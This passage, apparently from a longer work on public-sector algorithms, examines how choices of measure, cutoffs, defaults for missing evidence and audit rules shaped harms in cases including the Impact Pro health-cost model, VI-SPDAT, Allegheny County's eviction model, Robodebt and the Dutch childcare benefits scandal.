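There were reasons to predict cost: sicker people cost more on average, cost is well recorded, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues grant all this, but they point out that the programmes mainly prevented medical crises and raised spending on primary care and home help. A count of chronic conditions is much closer than cost to the purpose of the programmes, but it has its own faults. It gives mild and serious conditions the same weight, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which again hurts people who see doctors less.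 It also cannot show who would gain most from a nurse's attention.

### What followed the 2019 study

The researchers shared their results with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the predicted outcome to one that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

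On 25 October 2019, New York's insurance and health authorities told UnitedHealth Group to show that its Impact Pro software did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the news site Government Technology. They wrote that the software "appears to inherently prioritize white patients", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its cost model highly predictive of cost, which was true but which nobody had disputed.

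In 2024 the federal health department, HHS, issued a wider rule against discrimination, with a section on software and other tools that support decisions about patient care. Health organisations had to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools by 1 May 2025, but a reorganisation and changing priorities at the department made enforcement uncertain, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. HHS (2026) announced in June that a court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity and that its core protections remained.

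A later paper, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a measure of need, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the model's inputs in the same hospital problem. When a model learns from a stand-in for need, extra inputs can make it better at predicting the stand-in but worse at finding need.

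*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before use, proposes comparing a model's scores with a second measure of need. This measure must be independent of the outcome the model learned from, come from outside the model's own data, and be one a clinician could defend as tracking need and not just use of care. The scores pass if they put patients in a similar order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 means identical order. If no available measure meets these conditions, the result counts as information only, and the buyer should find a better measure. Chronic conditions and blood tests might have served for Impact Pro. But the result depends on which second measure the tester picks, so a score that ranks people by severity could pass against one defensible measure and fail against another that tracks expected gain.

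### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

Homelessness services faced the choice of measure more openly. Shelters and housing providers in the United States and Canada often used to help people in order of arrival. Both countries now require communities to assess everyone with a standard tool and set priorities using the score along with other information. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reports that communities choose the tool. Toronto uses a triage tool, for example, while London, Ontario, uses AI to predict who will become chronically homeless.

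Many American communities chose the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which OrgCode Consulting and the non-profit Community Solutions released in 2013. It is a short interview that staff or volunteers can carry out with little training, and most answers are yes, no or a number. The second version for single adults gives up to 17 points for age, housing history, risks, daily functioning and health. A person gets one point for sleeping outdoors and another for a total of four or more ambulance rides, hospital stays, police contacts and similar events in six months. Someone with 8 or more points should go on to an assessment for permanent housing with support, and someone with 4 to 7 should be assessed for shorter-term rental help. A lower total leads to no housing programme.

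The questionnaire is a rule-based system that defines need as a mix of present severity, risk and past use of services. A point for one counts the same as a point for another. Few people would defend that exact weighting, but critics can find it and dispute it, which patients could not do with Impact Pro.

Most criticism of the VI-SPDAT, a screening questionnaire used to prioritise people for housing, was about the answers. The interviewer, often a stranger, asks about drug use, mental illness, violence and sex for money, and people who don't disclose these things score lower. Critics also found that white people tended to score higher than people of colour in similar situations, and that the same person could get different scores on different occasions. Communities made these problems worse by treating the result of a quick screening as the final decision on who got housing. In early 2021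 OrgCode announced that it would phase the tool out, and some communities have since written their own questionnaires. The VI-SPDAT is still a common point of comparison, including for language models.

### Predicting homelessness in Allegheny County

Allegheny County scores child protection reports and applicants for housing, but it uses a waiting list for rental assistance. Tenants who receive an eviction notice can ask for money to cover their unpaid rent. The county checks that they qualify, adds them to the list and works through it in order. Some tenants have lost their homes by the time they reach the front.

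*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model developed with the county. The model estimates each person's chance of using homelessness services within the next 12 months, based on about 7,000 pieces of information per person from court records, county programmes and health services. It ranks everyone with a recent eviction case who is not already homeless, whether or not they have asked for help, and selects the 100 people with the highest chance because the county can help about 100 a month.

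The researchers tested the models on past years, using only data the county would have had on each date. On average, 20 of the 100 people the best models picked went on to use homelessness services. Picking at random would have found 2. Choosing the people whose landlords had held an eviction order longest, which roughly imitates the waiting list, would have found 3. A much simpler rule, which ranks people by how recently they were homeless, found 15.

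Scoring people who have not applied matters more than choosing between the complex model and the simple rule. In a typical monthly group, about 75 people became homeless within a year, and about 50 of them had never asked for help. They are in the same position as the non-applicants in Bradshaw's housing study. The best model found 28 per cent of the people who became homeless without having asked for help or received it, and the simple rule found 23 per cent. A county without the money or staff for machine learning could get most of the benefit from the simple rule, which needs only one date from the county's records.

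Unlike the VI-SPDAT, the model does not require tenants to answer questions, so nobody loses a place by refusing to tell a stranger about their drug use. But tenants cannot explain their circumstances, and they have less control over which information is used. The model may rate a tenant as low risk because no public office has a record of their troubles. Moon and Guha describe the opposite error, in which a model rates somebody as high risk because of past drug use even though that person is determined to be housed and independent.

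The outcome may also miss some people who lose their homes. The county's records include people who stay in shelters or enrol in rehousing programmes, but somebody who sleeps in a cousin's living room may not appear in them. Vajiac and colleagues saw this problem in an earlier project in Los Angeles, where only a small share of homeless people used county services. The measure of need therefore depends on service use again, this time through the outcome that the model predicts.

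Even a perfect forecast of homelessness would measure a tenant's risk, not how much aid would help. One tenant may owe a month's rent and need only that sum, while another may lose the next home too because of an untreated illness. The county's records come from years when some tenants received aid, so they don't show what would have happened to those tenants without it. There is good evidence that aid helps in general. In Chicago, people who called when a fund had money were 76 per cent less likely to become homeless in the next six months than people who called when it had run out. In a randomised trial in New York, families who received help spent an average of 10 nights in shelters over two years, compared with 32 for the others. Neither result shows that the people at highest risk gain most. Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomised trial to test whether aid helps the people their model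 selects.

Moon and Guha's review covers 57 papers on homelessness algorithms, nearly all from the United States and Canada. About half of the models predict risk. Moon and Guha think these models are mostly used to decide who should get services without fully accounting for what a person needs. Only nine of the papers looked at fairness or bias.

### Working back from a ranking to its values

A council that already has a ranking can instead ask what values would justify it. Björkegren and colleagues developed a method for this in a paper earlier titled "(Machine) Learning What Policies Value". They start from the observation that a ranking alone cannot show whether a programme puts a household first because the household will gain more or because the programme gives more weight to households of that kind.

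They describe the value that a policy places on helping household i as

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δv₁ᵢ + b₂Δv₂ᵢ + b₃Δv₃ᵢ + a)

Each Δv is the gain that help would bring the household on one outcome, such as consumption, health or schooling, and each b is the importance the policy gives to that outcome. The term a is the value of giving the help at all, whatever it achieves. The welfare weight w is the importance given to households with characteristics x, such as income or size. One household ranks above another if its ΔS is larger, allowing for some error in both.

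Suppose the town gives Ruth the place, and everyone agrees that visits would bring Omar a gain of 6 on some scale and Ruth a gain of 2. If only the gain counts, so that a is zero, the choice makes sense only if the town gives Ruth's welfare more than three times as much weight as Omar's. If the town also places a value of 2 on looking after anyone, the totals become 8 and 4, and any weight more than twice Omar's is enough. Many people who favor putting the worst off first would accept either weight, but few will have thought about which one to use.

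When there are thousands of households, the researchers first estimate how much each would gain, preferably using an experiment. Then they search for the values of w, b and a that make the observed ranking most likely.

Researchers tried the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of about $20 a month if they went to the doctor or sent their children to school. The government ranked households by a poverty score. It also randomly chose 320 villages to start the programme in 1998 and 186 to start in 2000, so researchers could compare the two groups. The payments raised household consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced children's sick days, but had little average effect on school attendance.

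The score ranked indigenous households about 60 per cent higher than similar non-indigenous households, but indigenous households also gained much more from the money. After the researchers took that into account, the implied welfare weight on indigenous households was about 17 per cent lower than on others. The score gave extra weight to households that were poorer, larger or less educated. A new score in 2003 made the weight on indigenous households slightly positive and reduced the weight on low income. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, the typical respondent also gave indigenous households a slightly positive weight.

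The method can also start from values and produce a ranking. Giving weight only to consumption would have moved indigenous and poorer households further up PROGRESA's ranking, while giving weight only to school attendance would have favoured richer and smaller households. An official who chooses "school days gained" as the measure of success could therefore shift an anti-poverty programme away from the poor without changing its stated aims.

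The method needs good estimates of who gains, and few welfare offices have run an experiment like Mexico's. It also needs some characteristics that affect a household's gain but that officials have no reason to value in themselves. For PROGRESA, the researchers used details of a household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did care about those details, perhaps as a sign of hardship that nobody recorded, the analyst would infer the wrong motive. Without such characteristics, an analyst can still assume some of the values, such as equal weight for everyone, and solve for the rest.

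Families choose how to spend the money, so the weights on consumption, health and schooling show how far the programme's valuation differs from the family's own. The near-zero estimate for children's sick days might mean only that the programme gave them the same weight as parents did. The method also treats any unmeasured effect as either absent or worthless.

The implied values may not be anybody's actual values. The officials who wrote the 1999 score may have misjudged who would gain, and so favoured or disfavoured groups by accident. An audit that reveals the implied values is still useful to the officials, who can change the score, and to outsiders. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) suggests that a local group could audit a proposed policy and bring the results to a public hearing, with or without the government's permission.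 The group would need the ranking rule and the estimates of gain, and the rule alone can be hard to get, as it was in Arkansas and Idaho.

### Cut-offs under a fixed budget

Whatever measure it uses, an office with limited money needs a cutoff. It can set a qualifying score and let the total cost vary, as Nebraska's eligibility rules do, or it can set the number of places, as Allegheny County does with its 100 a month. When the number of places is fixed, whether one person gets help depends on who else is on the list. A tenant ranked 95th in March could rank 105th in April and miss out with the same debts, because more people at high risk had received eviction notices. The hospital's 97th-percentile cutoff also depends on rank, so it would put forward three patients in every hundred even if everyone's health got worse.

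A cutoff like this reflects the budget, so on Lord Wilson's distinction an office should not tell a person below it that she does not need help. A letter that says "you ranked 105th and we could help 100" is also easier to check than one that says "you are not eligible".

An aid programme can spend money on better prediction or on more places, and the Allegheny figures allow a rough comparison. Replacing the simple rule with the best model finds 20 people a month who will become homeless, instead of 15. If the Chicago result applied to the 5 extra people, aid would keep about 4 of them out of homelessness. If the county kept the simple rule and bought more places instead, the next people on the list would probably be at lower risk than the first 100. If 10 per cent of them would become homeless without aid, the county would need 50 more places to find 5 more such people. At 2 per cent, the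 average for tenants facing eviction, it would need 250. The county could work out the real rate from its own records and compare the cost of the places with the cost of building and running the model. The 50 places would also pay the rent of 45 households who would have avoided homelessness anyway, which is still a benefit to a council that cares about hardship as well as homelessness.

Better prediction helps most where many places go to people who would have managed without them. In Allegheny County, about 80 of the 100 people the best model picks do not use homelessness services in the following year, so there is room to improve. Better prediction helps much less where nearly everyone on the list is in serious need, because a more accurate ranking then moves a place from one person in need to another. Better prediction would not help the officials choose between Ruth and Omar, but a second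 place would end their dispute.

Strict ranking also lets a small difference in score decide whether someone gets aid. In Moon and Guha's later comparison of ranking with fixed shares, people with moderate needs get nothing under ranking when the budget halves. Errors in the measure can also shut out people near the cutoff. Spending understated how sick Black patients were, so some of them fell just short of the 97th percentile and lost their automatic place to healthier white patients. An office can soften this by drawing lots among people whose scores are too close to tell apart. If the applicants ranked 81st to 120th have nearly the same score and 20 places remain, each would have a one-in-two chance. The lottery will sometimes pass over someone in slightly greater need, but strict ranking does too whenever the measure is wrong, and it passes over the same kinds of people every month.

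## What to assume when evidence is missing, as in Robodebt

Some people's records will have gaps, however well an office chooses its measure of need. Under the town's draft rule, a blank means "no help needed", so if Omar needs help washing but skips that question, he goes without it. The programmer could equally have made a blank mean "needs full help". If Omar can in fact wash alone, the town then provides help he doesn't need or, when places are limited, another applicant loses a place to him. Neither default is based on evidence about Omar, so choosing between them is a value judgment about who should lose out when the guess is wrong.

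In law, the burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing. Courts argue about it openly, but in software it may be a single setting that nobody outside the project sees. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme moved this burden from the state to hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits.

### How the scheme calculated debts

Since 2010, Australian law has tested benefit recipients' income fortnight by fortnight, as Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved a first settlement with Robodebt's victims. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, which adjusts their payments. Some misreport them, by mistake or on purpose, and the government is entitled to recover any overpayment.

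Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared these reports with the yearly pay that employers declared to the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the biggest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the mismatch, they required the employer to give details of each payment.

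Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the checking. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand documents and question witnesses, set out the method in its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in part:

1. The software compared a person's yearly pay, as the tax office recorded it, with the income the person had reported while on benefit. The first round covered 866,857 mismatches from the three financial years between 2010 and 2013.
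2. The department sent a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the mismatch or simply agreed with the figure, the software divided the pay evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. That period was often the whole year.
4. If the averaged pay in any fortnight was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the person as overpaid and raised a debt. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty.
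5. The department took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent in debt collectors.

People who agreed with the figure in the letter were often right, because it was what they had earned that year. The department did not warn them that it would spread the amount over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts that relied on this averaging.

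It was hard to prove the software wrong. The department asked about jobs from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in trials in 2015, so the department could have predicted that most would end up with an average in place of their real income.

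### Three people with the same tax record

A simplified example shows where the error comes from. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $150 a fortnight. Ana earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on the benefit, correctly reporting no income. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her $13,000 that year.

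Averaging spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights, or $500 each. That is $350 above the limit, so it would reduce her benefit by $175. The software calculates that Ana was overpaid $175 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit and raises a debt of $175 × 13 = $2,275, although she owes nothing.

Two other people might have the same tax record. Ben earns $500 every fortnight all year, claims benefit for the last 13 fortnights and reports no income. Carla has no work until she goes on benefit, then earns $1,000 a fortnight and reports none of it.

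| | Pay per fortnight before benefit | Pay per fortnight while on benefit | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,275 |
| Ben | $500 | $500 | $2,275 | $2,275 |
| Carla | $0 | $1,000 | $5,525 | $2,275 |

Averaging gives the right result only for Ben, whose pay was steady. Ana is charged for money she was entitled to, and Carla keeps $3,250 that she was not entitled to. Somebody has to find out when each of them was paid, because no calculation from the yearly total can distinguish the three cases.

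Few benefit recipients have pay as steady as Ben's. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the Commission and described the results in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the financial year for fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments, about 5 per cent of those on unemployment benefit or the payment for older students, and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income, and more than 80 per cent had periods when their income was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

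Deanna Amato's case was much like Ana's. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she earned $24,811 at a café in the year to June 2012 and became eligible for a student benefit only in late March. She later told the Commission that she had worked full-time for the first half of that year, then cut back to study. The department spread her pay evenly across all 26 fortnights, at about $954 each. In 2017 it sent three letters to a house she had left in 2014, when she was no longer receiving benefits and did not have to report a move. An officer phoned on two consecutive mornings in February 2018, left messages, and applied the averaged figure less than an hour after the second call.

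Victoria Legal Aid, whose lawyers ran Deanna Amato's case, put her debt at $2,754 in its *Explainer* (2019). The department seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. After she sued, it recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The department had evidence about Amato's fortnights because she had reported her income at the time. But the department told officers to use the tax office's data or income the department had already verified, and not to use what a person had reported unless the person confirmed it by phone. An applicant's own account is weaker evidence than a payslip, but unlike a yearly total, it is evidence about the right fortnight. Designers who write a rule for missing evidence should therefore also check what the system counts as missing.

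### Replacing the legal test

Nobody disputed the legal test. As Victoria Legal Aid noted in its legal argument, a person owes a debt under the Social Security Act "if, and only if" they were not entitled to the benefit. Entitlement depended on the person's actual income in each fortnight. The Commission explained that the rule was meant to help people in any fortnight when they earned little or nothing.

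A yearly test would also be defensible. One could argue that Ana should have saved part of her wages, and that someone who earns $13,000 in six months is no worse off than someone who earns it over twelve. That is why the town's list of value judgments includes the period over which an office measures need. But Australia's parliament had already chosen a fortnightly test. Robodebt replaced what the person earned in each fortnight, the measure in the Act, with what they would have earned if their pay had been steady, which the software could easily calculate.

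The officials who proposed the scheme had been told about the difference. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging. In it they stated that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. The Commission called this last statement false. An honest proposal would have asked parliament to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them, and the Commission had no doubt that parliament and the public would have objected.

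Robodebt is therefore little help in deciding how a system should handle rival definitions of need, because only one definition was in force. But it is strong evidence that a system can replace an agreed definition without an open decision to change it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Nebraska, where the regulation covers washing one's back but the assessment question does not. Comparing each step of the calculation with the words of the law catches this kind of error, and the lawyers made that comparison in 2014, before the software existed.

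### Warnings, harm and repayment

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January the news was full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from a debt collector. The Commission thought the government should have dropped or drastically revised the scheme then.

The department's best argument was about missing evidence. In 2017 an in-house lawyer at Social Services advised that officials could rely on averages "as a last resort" when a person had had the chance to supply income details and had not done so. The lawyer cited no statute or case. The advice made some sense, because if officials dropped every case in which the person didn't reply, anyone who had hidden income could keep the money by ignoring the letters. But a failure to reply is evidence of a debt only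 if people who owe money ignore letters more often than people who don't, and many of those who didn't reply had moved house. The department could also still have asked the employer, as it used to.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The department corrected those debts but did not appeal the rulings or stop averaging. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, but officials never had the opinion finalised. When another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case.

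In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that average pay could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's pay had been steady. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. Eight days later it conceded Amato's case. The judge noted in the orders that "no probative material" supported the assumption of equal pay every fortnight, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

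By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and promised refunds in 2020, but repayment could not undo the hardship, anxiety and shame of being treated as welfare cheats that many people described to the court. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement he approved lets bereaved relatives and partners claim for psychiatric illness.

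Views of what officials knew changed as documents came out. When Murphy approved the first settlement, of $112 million, in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to think it "a stuff-up". Two years later the Commission, which had over 958,000 government documents, reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Two members of the class action tried to use the new evidence to reopen the settlement, adding a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers.

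On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, in addition to the first, of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The government did not admit liability. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In 2015 ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

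### Four ways to handle a gap

The government had a real interest in recovering overpayments. Of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 got nothing from the first settlement, largely because their final debts weren't based on averaged income. Officials had calculated most of those debts from payslips, bank statements and other records that people supplied, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail at trial. Honest people can also be overpaid, because it is difficult to declare income correctly when pay periods don't match Centrelink's fortnights. If an office never checks, people who report their earnings carefully receive less than people who don't. When evidence is missing, the office can still choose among at least four responses.

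It can **ask again**, preferably from whoever can answer most easily. For Ana that is her former employer, who has the payroll records. The objection is that this takes too much staff time. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to check the first 866,857 mismatches. But according to the Commission, the old reviews had started with the largest mismatches and had probably already found most of the money. Checking the rest may not have been worth it for either side.

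A designer can estimate when checking with employers is worth the cost. Suppose 100 people have Ana's tax record, of whom 80 are like her and 20 are like Ben. Income averaging collects $45,500 that people owe and $182,000 that they do not. Asking all 100 employers collects only the $45,500, so the checks pay for themselves if each costs less than $455. If they cost more, the office can check a sample or only mismatches above a set amount, and accept that it will not recover some overpayments.

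Evidence also gets harder to find as time passes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended bringing back the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, which parliament had abolished. With a time limit, no one has to prove whether an old debt was owed, because the state cannot recover it after six years either way.

It can **pay provisionally** and correct the amount when the evidence arrives. This suits new claims from people who cannot wait. Amato also faced a gap in the evidence at this stage. In March 2012 the department rejected her first application because it was not satisfied with her proof of identity. She applied again that month and received her first payment in mid-June. Provisional payment would have covered some of those weeks, at the risk of paying somebody who was not entitled. Another drawback, which Robodebt illustrates, is that people who were overpaid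 may have already spent the money. An office that pays provisionally should say so at the time, correct the amount within weeks, and limit how much it will ask for back.

The equivalent for a suspected debt is to leave the money with the person until somebody resolves the question. The Commission recommended that staff not start or continue recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it. Some people would raise hopeless disputes to gain time, but the government would lose little by waiting, and Amato would have kept her tax refund.

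An AI system can **assume in the claimant's favour**, as Australian law did by requiring the government to establish a debt before collecting it. This protects the people who are least able to produce old records. It also rewards people who hid income and don't reply, so it works best with some checks that don't depend on their replies. When places are limited and a town treats every blank answer as "needs full help", people who skip questions will move ahead of people who answer them honestly.

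The 2026 settlement also had to deal with missing evidence, and it requires different proof from different groups. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving anything, because Beach thought it very likely that paying had caused them at least some stress and inconvenience. People who never paid, or who really owed at least as much as the government took, must show some other loss to receive a fixed $1,000. Anyone who wants more must document the harm. The administrator decides disputed facts on the balance of probabilities (whichever version is more likely), according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

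One class member objected that people in severe hardship could not afford the medical appointments that would have documented their distress, so the scheme again required victims to prove what they had been least able to record. That objection is fair for the larger claims. For the small ones, a designer can follow Beach's reasoning and presume in the person's favour when the presumption is very probably true and demanding proof would cost more than the sum justifies.

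Finally, it can **defer** the case to a person. This helps only if that person can find out more or depart from the default. An officer handled Amato's file, but officers had instructions to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough after two failed phone calls.

The right choice depends on why the evidence is missing and how easily the office can undo a mistake. An assessor could phone Omar about the blank, which takes a few minutes and is enough for most gaps on a form. If nobody can reach him and a place is free, the town could start visits and have the care worker record at the first one whether he can wash alone. If he and Ruth are competing for the last place, starting his visits provisionally would delay hers, so the town should send someone to his door before ranking them.

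## Whom to check and what a mistake costs, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An office that can't check every file has to decide which ones to check and what a person loses if a check finds a mistake. Both decisions are value judgments, and the person under investigation faces the effects of both. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a predictive model selected many of the people to check, and officials then applied a rule that could turn a small error into a debt of tens of thousands of euros.

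Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of registered childcare. Amnesty International's report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), puts the share at up to 96 per cent for low-income households and 33.3 per cent for high-income ones. Parents pay the rest, known as their own contribution. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so even careful families can end up owing money.

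About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The authority described the system as heavily reliant on trust and therefore open to abuse. Politicians had pushed for tougher checks since 2011. In the "Bulgarian fraud" that followed, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk classification model.

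### How the model picked families

Every month until November 2019, before payments went out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones. The finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains the method. Staff gave the software thousands of past applications that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The software identified features that were more common among the incorrect ones and gave each a weight. If errors were more frequent when the nursery was over 10 kilometres from home, for example, a longer distance raised the score. Other features lowered it. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

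The model used several dozen features, including the type of childcare, the family's income and benefit debts, the number of children, and whether the applicant had a partner. According to the magazine Linda, the ministry confirmed that a low income had raised the score at various times since at least March 2016 and that a higher income lowered it. A small parental contribution to the cost of childcare was another strong risk signal, because officials had found more errors among parents who paid little. The poorest families pay the smallest contributions, so this feature raised their scores further.

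Until October 2018 the childcare model also used the applicant's Dutch citizenship status as a feature. It counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and treated everyone else alike. To justify the feature, the ministry cited the Bulgarian fraud and the experience of staff that people without Dutch nationality sometimes found the forms difficult and made more errors. The deputy ombudsman questioned the feature in 2013. After hearing the tax authority's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The tax authority dropped the feature only when it stopped helping to predict errors.

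In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality is legitimately relevant to eligibility, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model did not test whether anyone's residence was lawful. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to the tax publisher Nextens. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty answered that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality. Amnesty's argument is stronger, since the citizenship feature raised the score of every applicant who was not Dutch.

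The model had another feature linked to nationality. In April 2022, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the model had used the age of a person's citizen service number (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). The tax authority's documentation described this as a way to determine how long somebody had been in the country. A designer who deletes a sensitive feature should therefore look for others that carry the same information.

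The model also learned from its own selections, because applications that officials checked for their high scores became new training examples. Staff added some randomly chosen applications too, which helps because a random sample shows how common errors are among families the model would not have picked. But the training labels depended on officials' decisions, and the ministry admits that officials wrongly corrected benefits when parents had not sent documents or the tax authority had failed to record them properly. If those cases went back into the model as incorrect applications, it learned to give higher scores to families who struggle with paperwork.

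### What happened after selection

The official who received a selected case did not know its score or the reason for it. The official often wrote to ask for documents and then decided whether the family met the legal conditions. Meanwhile, new applicants waited for their first payment, sometimes for months. Families already receiving the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

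The official count, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, covers 26,054 childcare benefit checks on cases that the risk classification model selected between 2014 and 2019. Officials stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of them, lowered it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. They asked for documents by letter in 18,306 cases, and parents sent nothing in 7,946 of those. In 6,699 cases officials stopped the benefit after a letter without sending a reminder, although the law required one when a parent had not replied in full.

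Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 63 per cent of the cases the model chose. Some of those families had just not answered a letter, and others had made an error that a milder rule would have treated as trivial. The figure therefore depends on the office's letters and its reading of the law as well as on how good the model was at finding errors. An office that wants to know how well its model works should have someone recheck a sample of the stopped cases, by phone if necessary, and count how many families were not entitled to the benefit.

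### All or nothing

Suppose a family has a childcare bill of €11,000. It receives €10,000 in benefit and pays €900 of its €1,000 contribution. Under the strict reading of the law, a parent who had not paid the whole contribution had no right to any of the benefit, so the tax authority would reclaim all €10,000 because €100 was unpaid. Under a proportional reading, the family would keep 90 per cent of the benefit because it paid 90 per cent of its contribution, and the tax authority would reclaim €1,000.

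Even then, somebody has to decide what the reclaim should be proportional to. Including the benefit, the family has paid €10,900 of its bill, or about 99.1 per cent, so a rule that compares the unpaid amount with the whole bill would reclaim only about €91. The choice matters most to poor families. In the next example, two families each have a bill of €10,000 and leave €100 of it unpaid, but one gets 96 per cent of its costs back and the other 33.3 per cent.

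| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €9,600 | €3,330 |
| Own contribution due | €400 | €6,670 |
| Reclaim under the strict rule | €9,600 | €3,330 |
| Reclaim in proportion to the contribution missed | €2,400 | €50 |
| Reclaim in proportion to the bill left unpaid | €96 | €33 |

None of the three rules mentions income, but for the same missing €100, the strict rule reclaims almost three times as much from the poorer family as from the richer one, and the rule based on the contribution reclaims 48 times as much. Only the third rule keeps the amount reclaimed close to the size of the mistake for both families. An agency that adopts "proportionate recovery" should run examples like these before it writes the formula.

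Parents who owed a large amount could also lose the option to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, if officials had marked a parent as a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, they added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. Parents with this label could not get a payment plan. Officials used the threshold to process thousands of requests for these plans faster. In the €11,000 example, the family owes far more than €3,000 under the strict reading and far less under the proportional one, so the choice of rule could also decide whether it had to repay all at once.

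The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, approved the strict, all-or-nothing reading for years. On 23 October 2019 it ruled instead that the tax authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and had to weigh the consequences for the family before reclaiming money. Parliament had not rewritten the statute, so the strict rule had been one possible reading of it all along. The court apologised to parents in 2021. In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry criticised it for continuing to approve the strict reading after the disastrous consequences had become known, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*.

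### Which harms came from the model

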